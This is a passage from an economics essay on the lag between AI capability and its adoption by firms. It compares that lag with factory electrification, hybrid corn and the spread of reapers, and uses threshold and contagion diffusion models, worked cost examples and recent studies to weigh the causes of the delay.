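These objections are sound. The heaviest users of almost any product use it several times as much as the typical user, and that alone doesn't show the typical user is missing out. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would both use it more and save more time with it. An experiment that trained randomly chosen workers in the advanced features would be better evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is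 an imperfect proxy and doesn't capture the most its tools can do.

Mollick writes that current models are "barely being used" and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are already good enough to transform large sections of the economy. Epoch AI tested the same two models on its own work and would have rejected or sent back everything they produced. These assessments differ partly because Epoch's models worked alone and had one attempt, whereas Mollick chose projects he knew well, noticed what was wrong and asked for new versions. He also had no employer's standard to meet, and he says the results have plenty of flaws. If he is right, current models mostly lack a person who knows the subject and has time to direct them, and such people are scarce in many workplaces.

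Thompson argues that the overhang formed because models improved so quickly, and that slowing their improvement would shrink it. In September 2026, he applied this argument to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". Thompson thinks Amodei's concern for safety is sincere, but that a slower pace would also benefit the leading AI companies commercially.

Wagner's model shows why better models can widen the gap without having much effect. If models can do 40 of 100 tasks and the surroundings allow 10, the expected number in use is 4, as long as the two are independent and firms use AI wherever they can. Here is how it changes if either improves by 20 tasks:

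| | Surroundings allow 10 | Surroundings allow 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Model can do 40 | 4 in use | 12 in use |
| Model can do 60 | 6 in use | 18 in use |

With the better model, only 2 more tasks are in use, and the number of unused abilities rises from 36 to 54. The same improvement in the surroundings brings 8 more tasks into use. If both improve, the gain is 14 tasks, which is 4 more than the two separate gains combined.

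### How to tell which limit matters more

The table also suggests a test. If a capability is environment-limited, a better model should have little effect, while a change in the setting should have a large effect even with the old model. If it is capability-limited, the reverse should hold. Karve and Wagner used this kind of design, varying the mutation rate and the environment separately. For Claude Code, programmers could do the same tasks with all four combinations of old and new model and old and new harness. If Thompson's argument is right, most of the gain would come from the harness.

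Without an experiment, we can look at what changed just before use increased. If use began soon after a better model arrived, as it did with Epoch's basic charts, that suggests earlier models weren't capable enough. If hospitals began using two-year-old models for drug refills shortly after a change in the law, the law had probably been the obstacle. This evidence is weaker when several things change at once, which happens often because companies tend to release new models and features together.

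Another method is to compare places that have the same model. OpenAI reports that people in Singapore send more than three times as many coding messages as the average user in a typical country. They all use ChatGPT, so better models can't explain the difference, though Singapore may simply have more programmers. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports executives' impressions from within companies. In almost every firm that had adopted AI aggressively, they said, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the firm as a whole struggled to benefit. If the other teams have the same models, something else is holding them back, but the successful teams may have had the work that suits AI best.

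Researchers can create the missing surroundings for AI in a test, which they can't do for fossils or historical inventions. For example, they can give a model simulated patient records and permission to authorise refills, and see how often it makes a mistake. If it does the job well, the delay in real hospitals comes from something other than the model's ability. If it does badly, changing the law would achieve little until models improve. Either result would help to predict what would end the delay. In evolution, Wagner says in Big Biology's *Sleeping Beauties*, people usually make such predictions only in hindsight.

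The result would apply only to the model tested, because a better model may need less from its surroundings. Companies often have to build special connections before an AI model can use their software. But when Mollick asked for a more cinematic trailer, GPT-6 Astra operated a video generator through his web browser, as a person would. A model that can use software this way doesn't have to wait for the special connections. Improving a model can therefore remove a limit that seemed to lie in its surroundings, though it can't remove a legal requirement for a pharmacist's signature.

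## Reorganising work around a new technology

A firm that buys a new technology already has buildings, jobs, pay schemes and habits that suit the old one. The firm can change these itself, unlike laws or the power grid, but doing so may still take decades. American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, yet manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Economists often use that delay as a guide to how long AI will take to change the economy.

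### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses reports by engineers and factory owners of the time to reconstruct how factories switched to electric power. Until late in the nineteenth century, one steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. It turned line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if workers were using only a few machines. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

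The first electric factories kept all of this. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts, and work on the factory floor went on as before. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The change did let a mill use power from a dam some distance away, and a small workshop could often buy electricity for less than it cost to run a small, inefficient steam engine.

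In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, probably the first to do this on a large scale, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. This arrangement, called group drive, let workers shut down one department while the others ran. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. It also removed many of the belt holes in floors and walls, through which fire could spread, so many manufacturers paid less for fire insurance.

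With unit drive, each machine has its own motor, so the shafts are no longer needed. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes.

| Arrangement | What stops when the drive fails | Where machines can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine and line shafts | A room or the whole factory | In rows along the shafts |
| One motor turning the same shafts | A room or the whole factory | In rows along the shafts |
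| Group drive | One group of machines | In departments, along a short shaft |
| Unit drive | One machine | Anywhere |

Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. His evidence is indirect, because nobody collected comprehensive figures on how factories distributed their power. He infers the timing from what engineers were debating, when toolmakers adapted their machines to motors, and when electric utilities began to supply most factories.

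### What unit drive saved

Judged by power bills alone, unit drive looked like a poor investment. Energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, and the full cost of driving machinery, including equipment and maintenance, was probably about 5 percent. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while the machines in a group rarely all ran at full load at once.

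The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Managers could place machines in the order that materials passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying things. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the building. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. Machines ran at steadier speeds because no belts slipped, and workers had more light and less oily dust. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could now be single-storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to support heavy shafts.

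In 1901 Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor who had co-founded an electric motor company, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent after installing electric motors, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. If those three made up half of a factory's costs (an assumed share), such a rise would cut the cost of each product by 8 to 12 percent. Halving the cost of driving the machinery would cut it by about 2.5 percent. The average gain in output was probably smaller than reported, because the reports came from people who were pleased enough with their new motors to talk about them at technical meetings.

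Unit drive also had to wait for other developments. Toolmakers built their machines for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for motors. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but factories couldn't easily vary their speed. That mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines, which each needed only a narrow range of speeds. Many factories also generated their own electricity until utilities could supply it cheaply. In 1909, 64 percent of factory motor capacity ran on electricity made on site, but ten years later 57 percent ran on purchased power.

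Utilities did some of the reorganising for their customers. In 1905, Detroit Edison announced that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation work free of charge. But few manufacturers wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, and David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electric motors before the 1920s largely to this reluctance.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

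Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power capacity that drove American factory machinery. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, when growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

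The economic historian Paul David made this history famous as a parallel to the computer. David (1989) wrote in *Computer And Dynamo* that people in 1900 might well have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

Replacing steam with electricity doesn't seem to fully explain the productivity gains. Electricity's share of power rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and by 25 in the 1920s, yet productivity surged only in the 1920s. One possible explanation is unit drive, which should have caused a jump in motor capacity. Horsepower per unit of capital in manufacturing barely changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36 percent over the next ten years.

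Other things also changed in the 1920s, and David and Wright don't credit electricity with all of the productivity growth. Purchased power became much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917, which mattered because a firm could now build a new factory without building a power station for it. The lower price can't have raised productivity much directly, because even free power would have cut a factory's costs by 3 percent at most.

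The end of mass immigration is harder to rule out as a cause of the productivity gains of the 1920s. More than a million Europeans a year came to the United States in the decade before 1914, until the war and then the laws of 1921 and 1924 stopped them. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. If firms had merely replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital would have fallen, as it had for 40 years. Instead it rose by about half in the 1920s, and the industries in which it rose most also tended to gain most in output per worker. Better factory layouts would have this effect, and so would better workers. Firms were hiring more selectively and keeping their workers longer, and national statistics can't separate the two causes.

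Henry Ford's assembly line also spread in the 1920s. David and Wright treat it as part of electrification, since power delivered by wires suited it better than power delivered by shafts. Counting it this way makes electricity's contribution larger by definition.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, compared electrification and productivity growth in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. British and German factories used about as much electricity per worker in 1925 as American ones had in 1912. In Britain, growth in output per worker rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1913–29 to 2.5 percent in 1929–37, and in Japan it also sped up late. In Germany, however, it barely rose, from 2.7 percent a year in 1902–13 to 2.8 percent in 1925–38. Ristuccia and Solomou attribute this to the aftermath of the First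 World War and a heavily regulated economy, and conclude that electrification may have been necessary for a surge in productivity growth but was not sufficient.

They also date the American acceleration to 1906–24, earlier than David and Wright do. If they are right, the lag from the first factory motors was closer to 25 years than to 40, and group drive or something unrelated to electricity must have started the rise. But their statistical method smooths the data, which may make a sudden jump in the 1920s look like a gradual rise that began earlier.

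### Cotton mills in North Carolina

In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) used state reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills to test whether the factories that electrified were the ones that became more productive, which national totals can't show. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. By comparing each mill before and after it electrified, and with mills that hadn't electrified, Damron found that electrification raised output per worker by 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent.

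Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This supports the view that adding motors to an old system achieves little. It is weaker evidence than the before-and-after result, because it compares different mills, and the fully electric ones may have been newer or better run. The reports also don't show how a mill used its motors, so an all-electric mill could still have had line shafts.

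Damron's 9 percent is also much too small to explain the surge. If 78 percent of mills electrified and each gained 9 percent, the industry's productivity would rise by 7 percent over 21 years. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing rose by 76 percent in the ten years after 1919. Other industries may have gained more than cotton, and mills may have kept improving their layouts for years after they electrified. Still, the result fits better with the studies Damron cites that attribute between a quarter and a half of the surge to electrification than with accounts that attribute nearly all of it to electrification.

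The mills' choices also help explain the delay. After 1915, the great majority of new mills chose electricity, while many old ones kept their steam engines or water wheels. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 didn't use electricity. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns that had no electrified mill. Mills that began with low productivity were no slower to electrify than others, so bad management alone doesn't explain the delay.

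### Telephone operators and football makers

A single company can also take decades to reorganise work around a new technology. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied AT&T, the American telephone company, where operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half of the workforce. Inventors had built automatic switches by about 1890, and some smaller companies used them well before AT&T began its general conversion in 1919. AT&T did not finish until 1978.

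Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T had built nearly every other part of its business around telephone operators, who helped callers find numbers and recorded calls for billing. To do without them, the company needed telephones with dials, new numbers and directories, a new way of billing, and customers who were willing to dial. Automation began only after AT&T had adapted the switches and the business to each other, and at first it was profitable only in larger markets.

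AT&T's managers wanted the change once it became profitable, but employees may not want a change even when it is profitable for their firm. David Atkin and colleagues found this in an experiment with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. They designed a cutting die that got more panels out of each sheet of artificial leather and gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms. Fifteen months later, only a handful were using it.

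The firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down at first. A cutter who worked 10 percent more slowly for a few weeks would lose a tenth of his pay, while the owner kept the savings in leather. Some workers therefore told their employers that the die was no good, and the owners had no easy way to check. In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in some of the firms about a month's wages if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. Significantly more of those firms then adopted it. The experiment covered only 31 firms, but it was randomised. The payment was tiny compared with what a firm stood to save.

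### Redesigning work around AI

The best evidence that AI pays more when firms reorganise comes from an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave all the startups AI tools and training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The firms that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They didn't want to hire more people, and they sought 39.5 percent less outside investment.

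Most of the extra revenue went to the most successful tenth of firms. Suppose 90 out of 100 startups earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $10,000 each. If those ten rise to $27,000 each and the other 90 gain nothing, average revenue is 1.9 times as high. The programme also lasted only ten weeks, so it can't show whether the gains persisted.

Like the new cotton mills, startups have little to replace. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that replaced the work of a dispatcher, a bookkeeper, a scheduler and debt collectors with a chain of AI modules. An established company would have to keep serving customers during such a change, and would need the staff whose jobs were at risk to explain how the work was done.

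Many startups avoid this problem by building AI into what they sell. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) finds, from product descriptions and job advertisements, that this is a primary way startups grow without large teams, in addition to adding AI tools to existing work.

AI can speed up one step of a job without speeding up the others, as it has in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who began using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. By the time developers had autonomous coding agents, their commits (saved changes to code) had risen by 180 percent. According to MIT Sloan, they started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

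People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A standard formula shows how tight this limit is. Let *A* be AI effort and *H* human effort, both starting at 1 and counting equally (an assumption made here for simplicity):

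output = (½ · *A*⁻³ + ½ · *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. Even if *A* rises without limit, output rises by 26 percent, so only a change in the human part of the work can add much more.

Better organisation inside firms may not be enough. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use. If people have no time for more apps, a company that releases them faster will mostly take users from other companies.

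Some of the disruption falls on the best workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment in customer service on Alibaba's shopping platform, found that an AI assistant sped up service and raised customers' ratings. But it seemed to disrupt the way top performers worked, though the experiment couldn't prove that this caused their difficulties. As in Sialkot, the people whose skill a firm relies on most may have the least to gain from a new method, and other staff are likely to listen to them.

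In established firms, reorganisation has been partial. McElheran and colleagues found that the early losses of American factories that adopted industrial AI, the dip in the J-curve, were concentrated in older businesses. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) uses job advertisements to examine whether firms were rewriting jobs or hiring for different ones. The jobs' visible characteristics explained part of the change in exposure to AI, and about 90 percent of that part came from changes in the mix of occupations. For senior jobs, firms mostly changed which positions they advertised, while for junior jobs they also changed the tasks. Advertisements can't show how firms have changed the work of existing employees, so this method probably misses some redesign.

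*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to records of how employees used them up to March 2026. Firms differed widely in how quickly and broadly they adopted the product, and were still learning how to fit it into their work. Two of the contributors were paid contractors for OpenAI, and the data cover only firms that had bought its product.

One organisation in four has changed how work is done to make the most of AI, and fewer than half have got beyond pilot projects, according to The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*. A British technology company commissioned the underlying report, which combines earlier studies with expert interviews. "Changed how work is done" could mean anything from adding a checklist to removing a department.

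*Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) reports similar accounts from executives. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Others said that whole workflows might need redesigning. Fear of liability is another obstacle. Banks worry about having to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want, and a consultant told Peck that companies that might be liable were stopping. These are anecdotes, some of them from consultants who sell help with reorganisation. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists organisations' natural resistance to change as an obstacle to its growth, and Anthropic too has a reason to prefer this explanation, since it places the problem with customers' habits rather than its models.

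New procedures should take less time than new factories, because a firm can change an approval process without constructing a building. But AI models change much faster than electric motors did. A company that spends a year building checks around one model's typical mistakes may find that the next model makes different ones. This gives managers a reason to wait, even if redesigning the work would already be profitable. Factory owners faced a slower version of the same problem. Those who installed group drive around 1905 had to write off working equipment if they switched to unit drive once it became the better choice.

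## How cost and profit govern the speed of adoption

Many American factories kept their steam engines for years after others had switched to electric motors. Scrapping a working engine wasn't yet profitable for them, so their owners weren't necessarily badly informed. A new technology can be worth its cost to one user and not to another. Economists' two main explanations for how it spreads are that it becomes cheap enough for more users and that more users learn that it works.

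### Reapers and the size of a farm

Paul David developed the cost-based account of adoption while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) looks back on that work. Cyrus McCormick's reaper dates from 1834, but many farmers in the American Midwest bought one much later. A reaper cost the same whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, and farmers couldn't easily rent one, so it was profitable only on farms with more than a certain acreage of grain. That break-even acreage fell as McCormick improved the machine and as it became cheaper relative to harvest wages. Owners of small farms could therefore have known all about reapers from the start and still have been right to buy late.

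In what economists call a threshold model, each user adopts a technology when the gain exceeds the cost of switching, so users with smaller gains adopt as the cost falls. Suppose a tool costs $640,000 a year, its price halves every year, and every firm knows exactly what it would save by using it. The median firm would save $10,000 a year, a third of firms would save more than $20,000, and a fifth would save more than $40,000. Each time the saving doubles, the ratio of firms above it to firms below it halves.

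| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per year | $640,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $625 |
| Share of firms that buy | 1.5% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

This is a logistic curve, even though no firm learned from another. In general, if the price falls at a rate *λ* and *γ* measures how alike potential users are, the ratio of users to non-users grows at the rate *γ* · *λ*. In the table *γ* is 1, and adoption takes eight years to rise from 6 to 94 percent. If the price fell just as fast but firms were more alike, with *γ* at 2, the rise would take four years, and if firms were identical, they would all buy on the same day.

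David points out that the speed of such an adoption curve depends only on how fast the threshold falls and how widely users differ, so it doesn't show how profitable the technology is. Even a tool that brings its users large savings will stop spreading at 20 percent of firms if its price stops falling at that point.

### Learning from other users

In 1961 Edwin Mansfield, who studied how industrial firms took up new equipment, proposed a mechanism borrowed from the spread of disease. People who haven't adopted an innovation learn its value by meeting people who have. This too produces a logistic curve, whose speed depends on how readily a newly informed person adopts. Mansfield expected the speed to be higher for more profitable innovations. His model can't explain how the process begins, because growth is zero when nobody has adopted. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, dealt with this in 1969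 by adding people who adopt without any prompting from other users:

d*P*/d*t* = (*p* + *q* · *P*) · (1 − *P*)

Here *P* is the share who have adopted, *p* represents outside influences such as advertising, and *q* represents imitation. Marketing departments still use the Bass model to forecast sales of new products.

Since contagion and a falling threshold can produce the same curve, a good fit to the curve doesn't show which one is driving adoption. The two explanations imply different remedies for slow adoption. If people lack information, a government can speed up adoption with demonstrations and advice, but if the innovation isn't yet profitable for them, demonstrations will give them no reason to adopt it.

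One way to distinguish the contagion and threshold models is to see whether adoption continues after the price stops falling. Under contagion it does, as the news spreads, while under the threshold model it stops. Another is to see who adopts first. The threshold model predicts the users with the most to gain, and contagion predicts those with the most contact with earlier adopters. These are often the same users, since large firms tend to gain more and to be better connected.

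### Hybrid corn in 31 states

The classic study of profit and adoption, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), is about corn bred by crossing specially inbred lines, which yields roughly 15 to 20 percent more than the older open-pollinated varieties. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each region's climate, soil and pests, so Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of "a method of inventing".

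Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. This reduced each area's history to a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. He dated the start from the year in which hybrids reached a tenth of their eventual acreage. Here are six of the states, with his speeds converted into years:

| State | Start | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
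|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 6 | 91% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 10 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 13 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 10 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 9 | 80% |

The start of hybrid corn adoption in a region depended mostly on seed companies and public research stations, because farmers couldn't plant hybrids nobody had bred for their area. Companies went first to places with a lot of corn close together, where a salesman could sell more seed per visit. The method that made hybrid seed practical came from Connecticut, but the business took off in the Midwestern Corn Belt.

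Profit explains the starting dates for hybrid corn less well than it first appears. Across states, the density of corn acreage alone accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, while how far a state could use breeding lines from the Corn Belt accounts for almost four fifths. When Griliches grouped districts by the year they started, density and the starting dates of neighbouring areas together accounted for 98 percent. But grouping districts by starting date averages away much of the variation that density fails to explain.

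Griliches explained differences in the speed of adoption using average corn acreage per farm and the yield before hybrids arrived. A 20 percent improvement adds eight bushels an acre on land that yields 40, but only four on land that yields 20. The two measures accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. They also accounted for 71 percent of the variation in ceilings, the levels at which use stopped rising, but only 39 percent among the smaller districts, even with a measure of farm capital added. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that use had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were so low and variable that hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

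He acknowledged several weaknesses in his data. Government statisticians were told to adjust doubtful figures with a growth curve, so the logistic curves may fit partly because the data had already been smoothed. His three sources for the advantage of hybrids over older seed disagreed in the places he checked. He also found it hard to tell whether adoption was slow because of poor corn or because of the farmers' poverty, since the two usually occurred together.

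By Griliches's estimate, Kansas farmers earned 300 to 1,000 percent on the extra cost of hybrid seed, yet adoption there took ten years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Year-to-year changes in corn and seed prices explained almost none of the pattern. In Iowa, almost no farmers planted their whole crop with hybrids the first time they tried them. This suggests that adoption took time because farmers were finding out whether the new seed worked, as in the contagion account.

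David offers a different reason. Hybrid plants needed more fertiliser and water to reach their potential, which could mean buying tanks and digging wells. They also made weeds a bigger problem, and after a failed harvest a family needed cash to buy seed for the next year. The return on seed alone therefore overstates what many farmers stood to gain, and some who held out may have been right to do so. Farmers probably differed in what they knew and what they would gain, and state averages can't separate the two.

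Rural sociologists objected that Griliches had neglected how well hybrids fitted farmers' existing practices and beliefs. He replied that this fit affected both actual and perceived profitability, so the two explanations were not alternatives. The reply was reasonable, but it weakened his claim, because if profitability includes everything that might put a farmer off, "profitability explains adoption" is nearly impossible to refute.

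### Two centuries of adoption lags

Griliches compared states within one country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country uses it. If we plot each country's use of a technology over time, relative to its income, later adoption shifts the curve to the right and lower use shifts it down. The shift to the right gives the adoption lag, and the shift down gives the intensity of use.

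Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, a technology reached a country an average of 42 years after its invention. This lag was 130 years for spinning machinery (invented in 1779), 47 for electricity, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. Lags shrank most in poor countries, which narrowed the gap in arrival dates between them and rich countries. But non-Western countries used these technologies on average about half as intensively as Western ones, and the difference was larger for more recent inventions. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in lags and intensity account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, with lags mattering more in the nineteenth century and intensity in the twentieth.

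Some of the shortening of adoption lags comes from the method. A technology invented in 1983 can't show a 50-year lag in data that end a few decades later, and countries it hasn't reached don't appear at all. Comparisons among older inventions avoid this problem and also show a decline, from about 70 years for railways to 36 for cars. The estimates were plausible and precise for only 65 percent of country-technology pairs.

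Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged, but the threshold model suggests one reason. A machine that replaces an hour of work saves less money where wages are lower. The first few buyers in a poor country may get the machine soon after its invention, while for most employers there it still costs more than the labour. The threshold model is limited, however, because it predicts whether people buy something, not how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve once intensity is counted.

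The latest estimates, which add mobile networks and clean energy, come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. It puts the average adoption lag at 41 years for 31 technologies. The lag was only 2 years for 4G mobile networks, but 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power, longer than for the telephone. Solar cells date from 1954 and electric cars, by this count, from 1973, so recently invented technologies don't always arrive quickly.

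Fink and colleagues also find that developing economies use 4G about 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones, which would reverse the old divergence. But their figures for mobile networks count the people who live within range of a signal, so a village with 4G coverage and few smartphones would count as a heavy user.

Firms also differ in when they adopt a new technology and how much they use it. They use it first for a narrow set of tasks and later for more general ones, according to work by Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors cited in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). The report finds that early use of Anthropic's model Claude was concentrated in a few places and tasks, and that use per person was much higher in richer countries.

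### What cheaper AI models do to the curve

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling very quickly, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found declines of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the typical decline at about 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

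If price were the only obstacle to adoption and it fell 13-fold each year, the tool in the earlier example would go from 1 percent of firms to 99 percent in under four years. The price also falls for people who run models themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

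Among businesses that already use Claude, price seems to matter less than what the model can do and what the task is worth. Appel and colleagues found that companies using Claude through its programming interface, where they pay for each use, were only weakly sensitive to cost, and the tasks they used it for most tended to be the more expensive ones. The data leave out companies that found Claude too expensive to use at all, so they understate how much price matters.

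A firm also pays for things other than the model. Suppose each firm using the tool in the earlier example spends another $20,000 a year on checking, insurance, legal advice and keeping data in order, and that this cost doesn't fall.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that buys, price only | 1.5% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Share that buys, with other costs | 1.5% | 5% | 14% | 25% | 31% | 33% |

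Price cuts alone will not get more than a third of firms to buy the tool. The curves almost coincide for the first two years, so someone who looked only at those years would wrongly conclude that adoption depended only on cheaper models. By year 8, making the tool free would raise adoption by less than 3 percentage points, while halving the other costs would raise it by 14.

### Liability, regulation, trust and data

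The other costs fall for different reasons, if they fall at all. The expected cost of liability is the chance of a harmful mistake multiplied by the damages. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and each harmful answer costs the firm $5,000, liability adds an average of $5 to the cost of every answer, whether producing the answer costs 30 cents or nothing. Better models can reduce this cost by making fewer mistakes, and contracts or laws can reduce it by shifting the damages to someone else. Uncertainty about who would pay can discourage adoption as much as a known cost, because the firm can't easily insure against it.

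Regulation may forbid a use outright, however cheap it is. It may also impose a fixed cost, such as an approval process, which a large firm can spread over many more uses than a small one. Large firms then adopt first, just as large farms bought reapers first. Rules can also protect existing suppliers. Griliches found that some American states used their police powers to protect local seed producers from big outside companies, and he thought this did farmers no good.

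Of the obstacles to adoption, the need for trust fits the contagion account best. A hospital manager may believe a vendor's figures and still want to hear from another hospital that has used the system for a year. A cheaper model does little to provide that experience, but it makes small trials more affordable, and Iowa's farmers came to accept hybrid corn through trials.

Appel and colleagues suggest that a model needs the right context for complex work, and that some firms may have to modernise their data and reorganise to provide it. Most of this is a one-off expense. Suppose a company must spend $200,000 on its records before a model can answer customers' questions, and each answer then saves $2. The company breaks even after 100,000 questions. If the model's price per answer drops from 30 cents to 2 cents, the saving rises to $2.28 and the company breaks even after about 88,000 questions.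 At 20,000 questions a year, it would recover its money in about 4.4 years instead of five, which may not be enough to change its decision.

### Waiting for a better version

Rapid improvement can itself delay adoption. David and a colleague, Olsen, worked out in 1984 when a firm should buy a long-lasting machine whose price keeps falling. By waiting another year, the firm gives up that year's benefit, *B*. It saves the interest on the purchase price *k*, and it avoids the loss from buying just before the price drops. If *r* is the interest rate and *d* the rate at which the price falls, the firm should buy only when

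*B* > (*r* + *d*) · *k*

If interest is 5 percent and the machine's price is stable, a firm should pay up to $400,000 for a machine that never wears out and brings in $20,000 a year. If the price is falling continuously at a rate of 30 percent a year, the firm should wait until the machine costs about $57,000, which happens about six and a half years after the price falls below $400,000. Buying during those years would be profitable, but waiting would be more profitable.

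Waiting to buy can also slow the improvement that people are waiting for. Manufacturers often learn to make machines better and more cheaply by making more of them. If most customers hold off because they expect lower prices, manufacturers gain less experience and prices fall more slowly than the customers expected.

Most firms rent AI models by the month or by usage, so they can switch when a better one comes out and have little reason to wait for it. Hybrid seed was similar, since farmers bought it again every year. But a firm can't easily recover the money it spends fitting its software and procedures to a particular model.

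Suppose that work costs $200,000 today and would bring in $100,000 a year. If managers expect next year's models to cut the cost to $50,000, waiting a year saves $150,000 and gives up $100,000 in income, so they should wait, even though the project would pay for itself in two years. That expectation is plausible, because GPT-6 Astra could already operate a video generator through Mollick's web browser without a special connection. A year later, cutting the cost by another three quarters would save only $37,500, so the firm should go ahead. Firms therefore tend to stop waiting on their own when costs fall by a steady percentage, because each fall saves fewer dollars than the one before. They stop sooner if staff learn things from the current model that will help them use the next one.

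Adoption statistics don't distinguish firms that are waiting to adopt AI from firms that have no use for it. If AI progress slowed, the waiting firms would have less reason to hold off, but the others would still have no use for AI.

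## AI's spread and its effects on output and jobs up to late 2026

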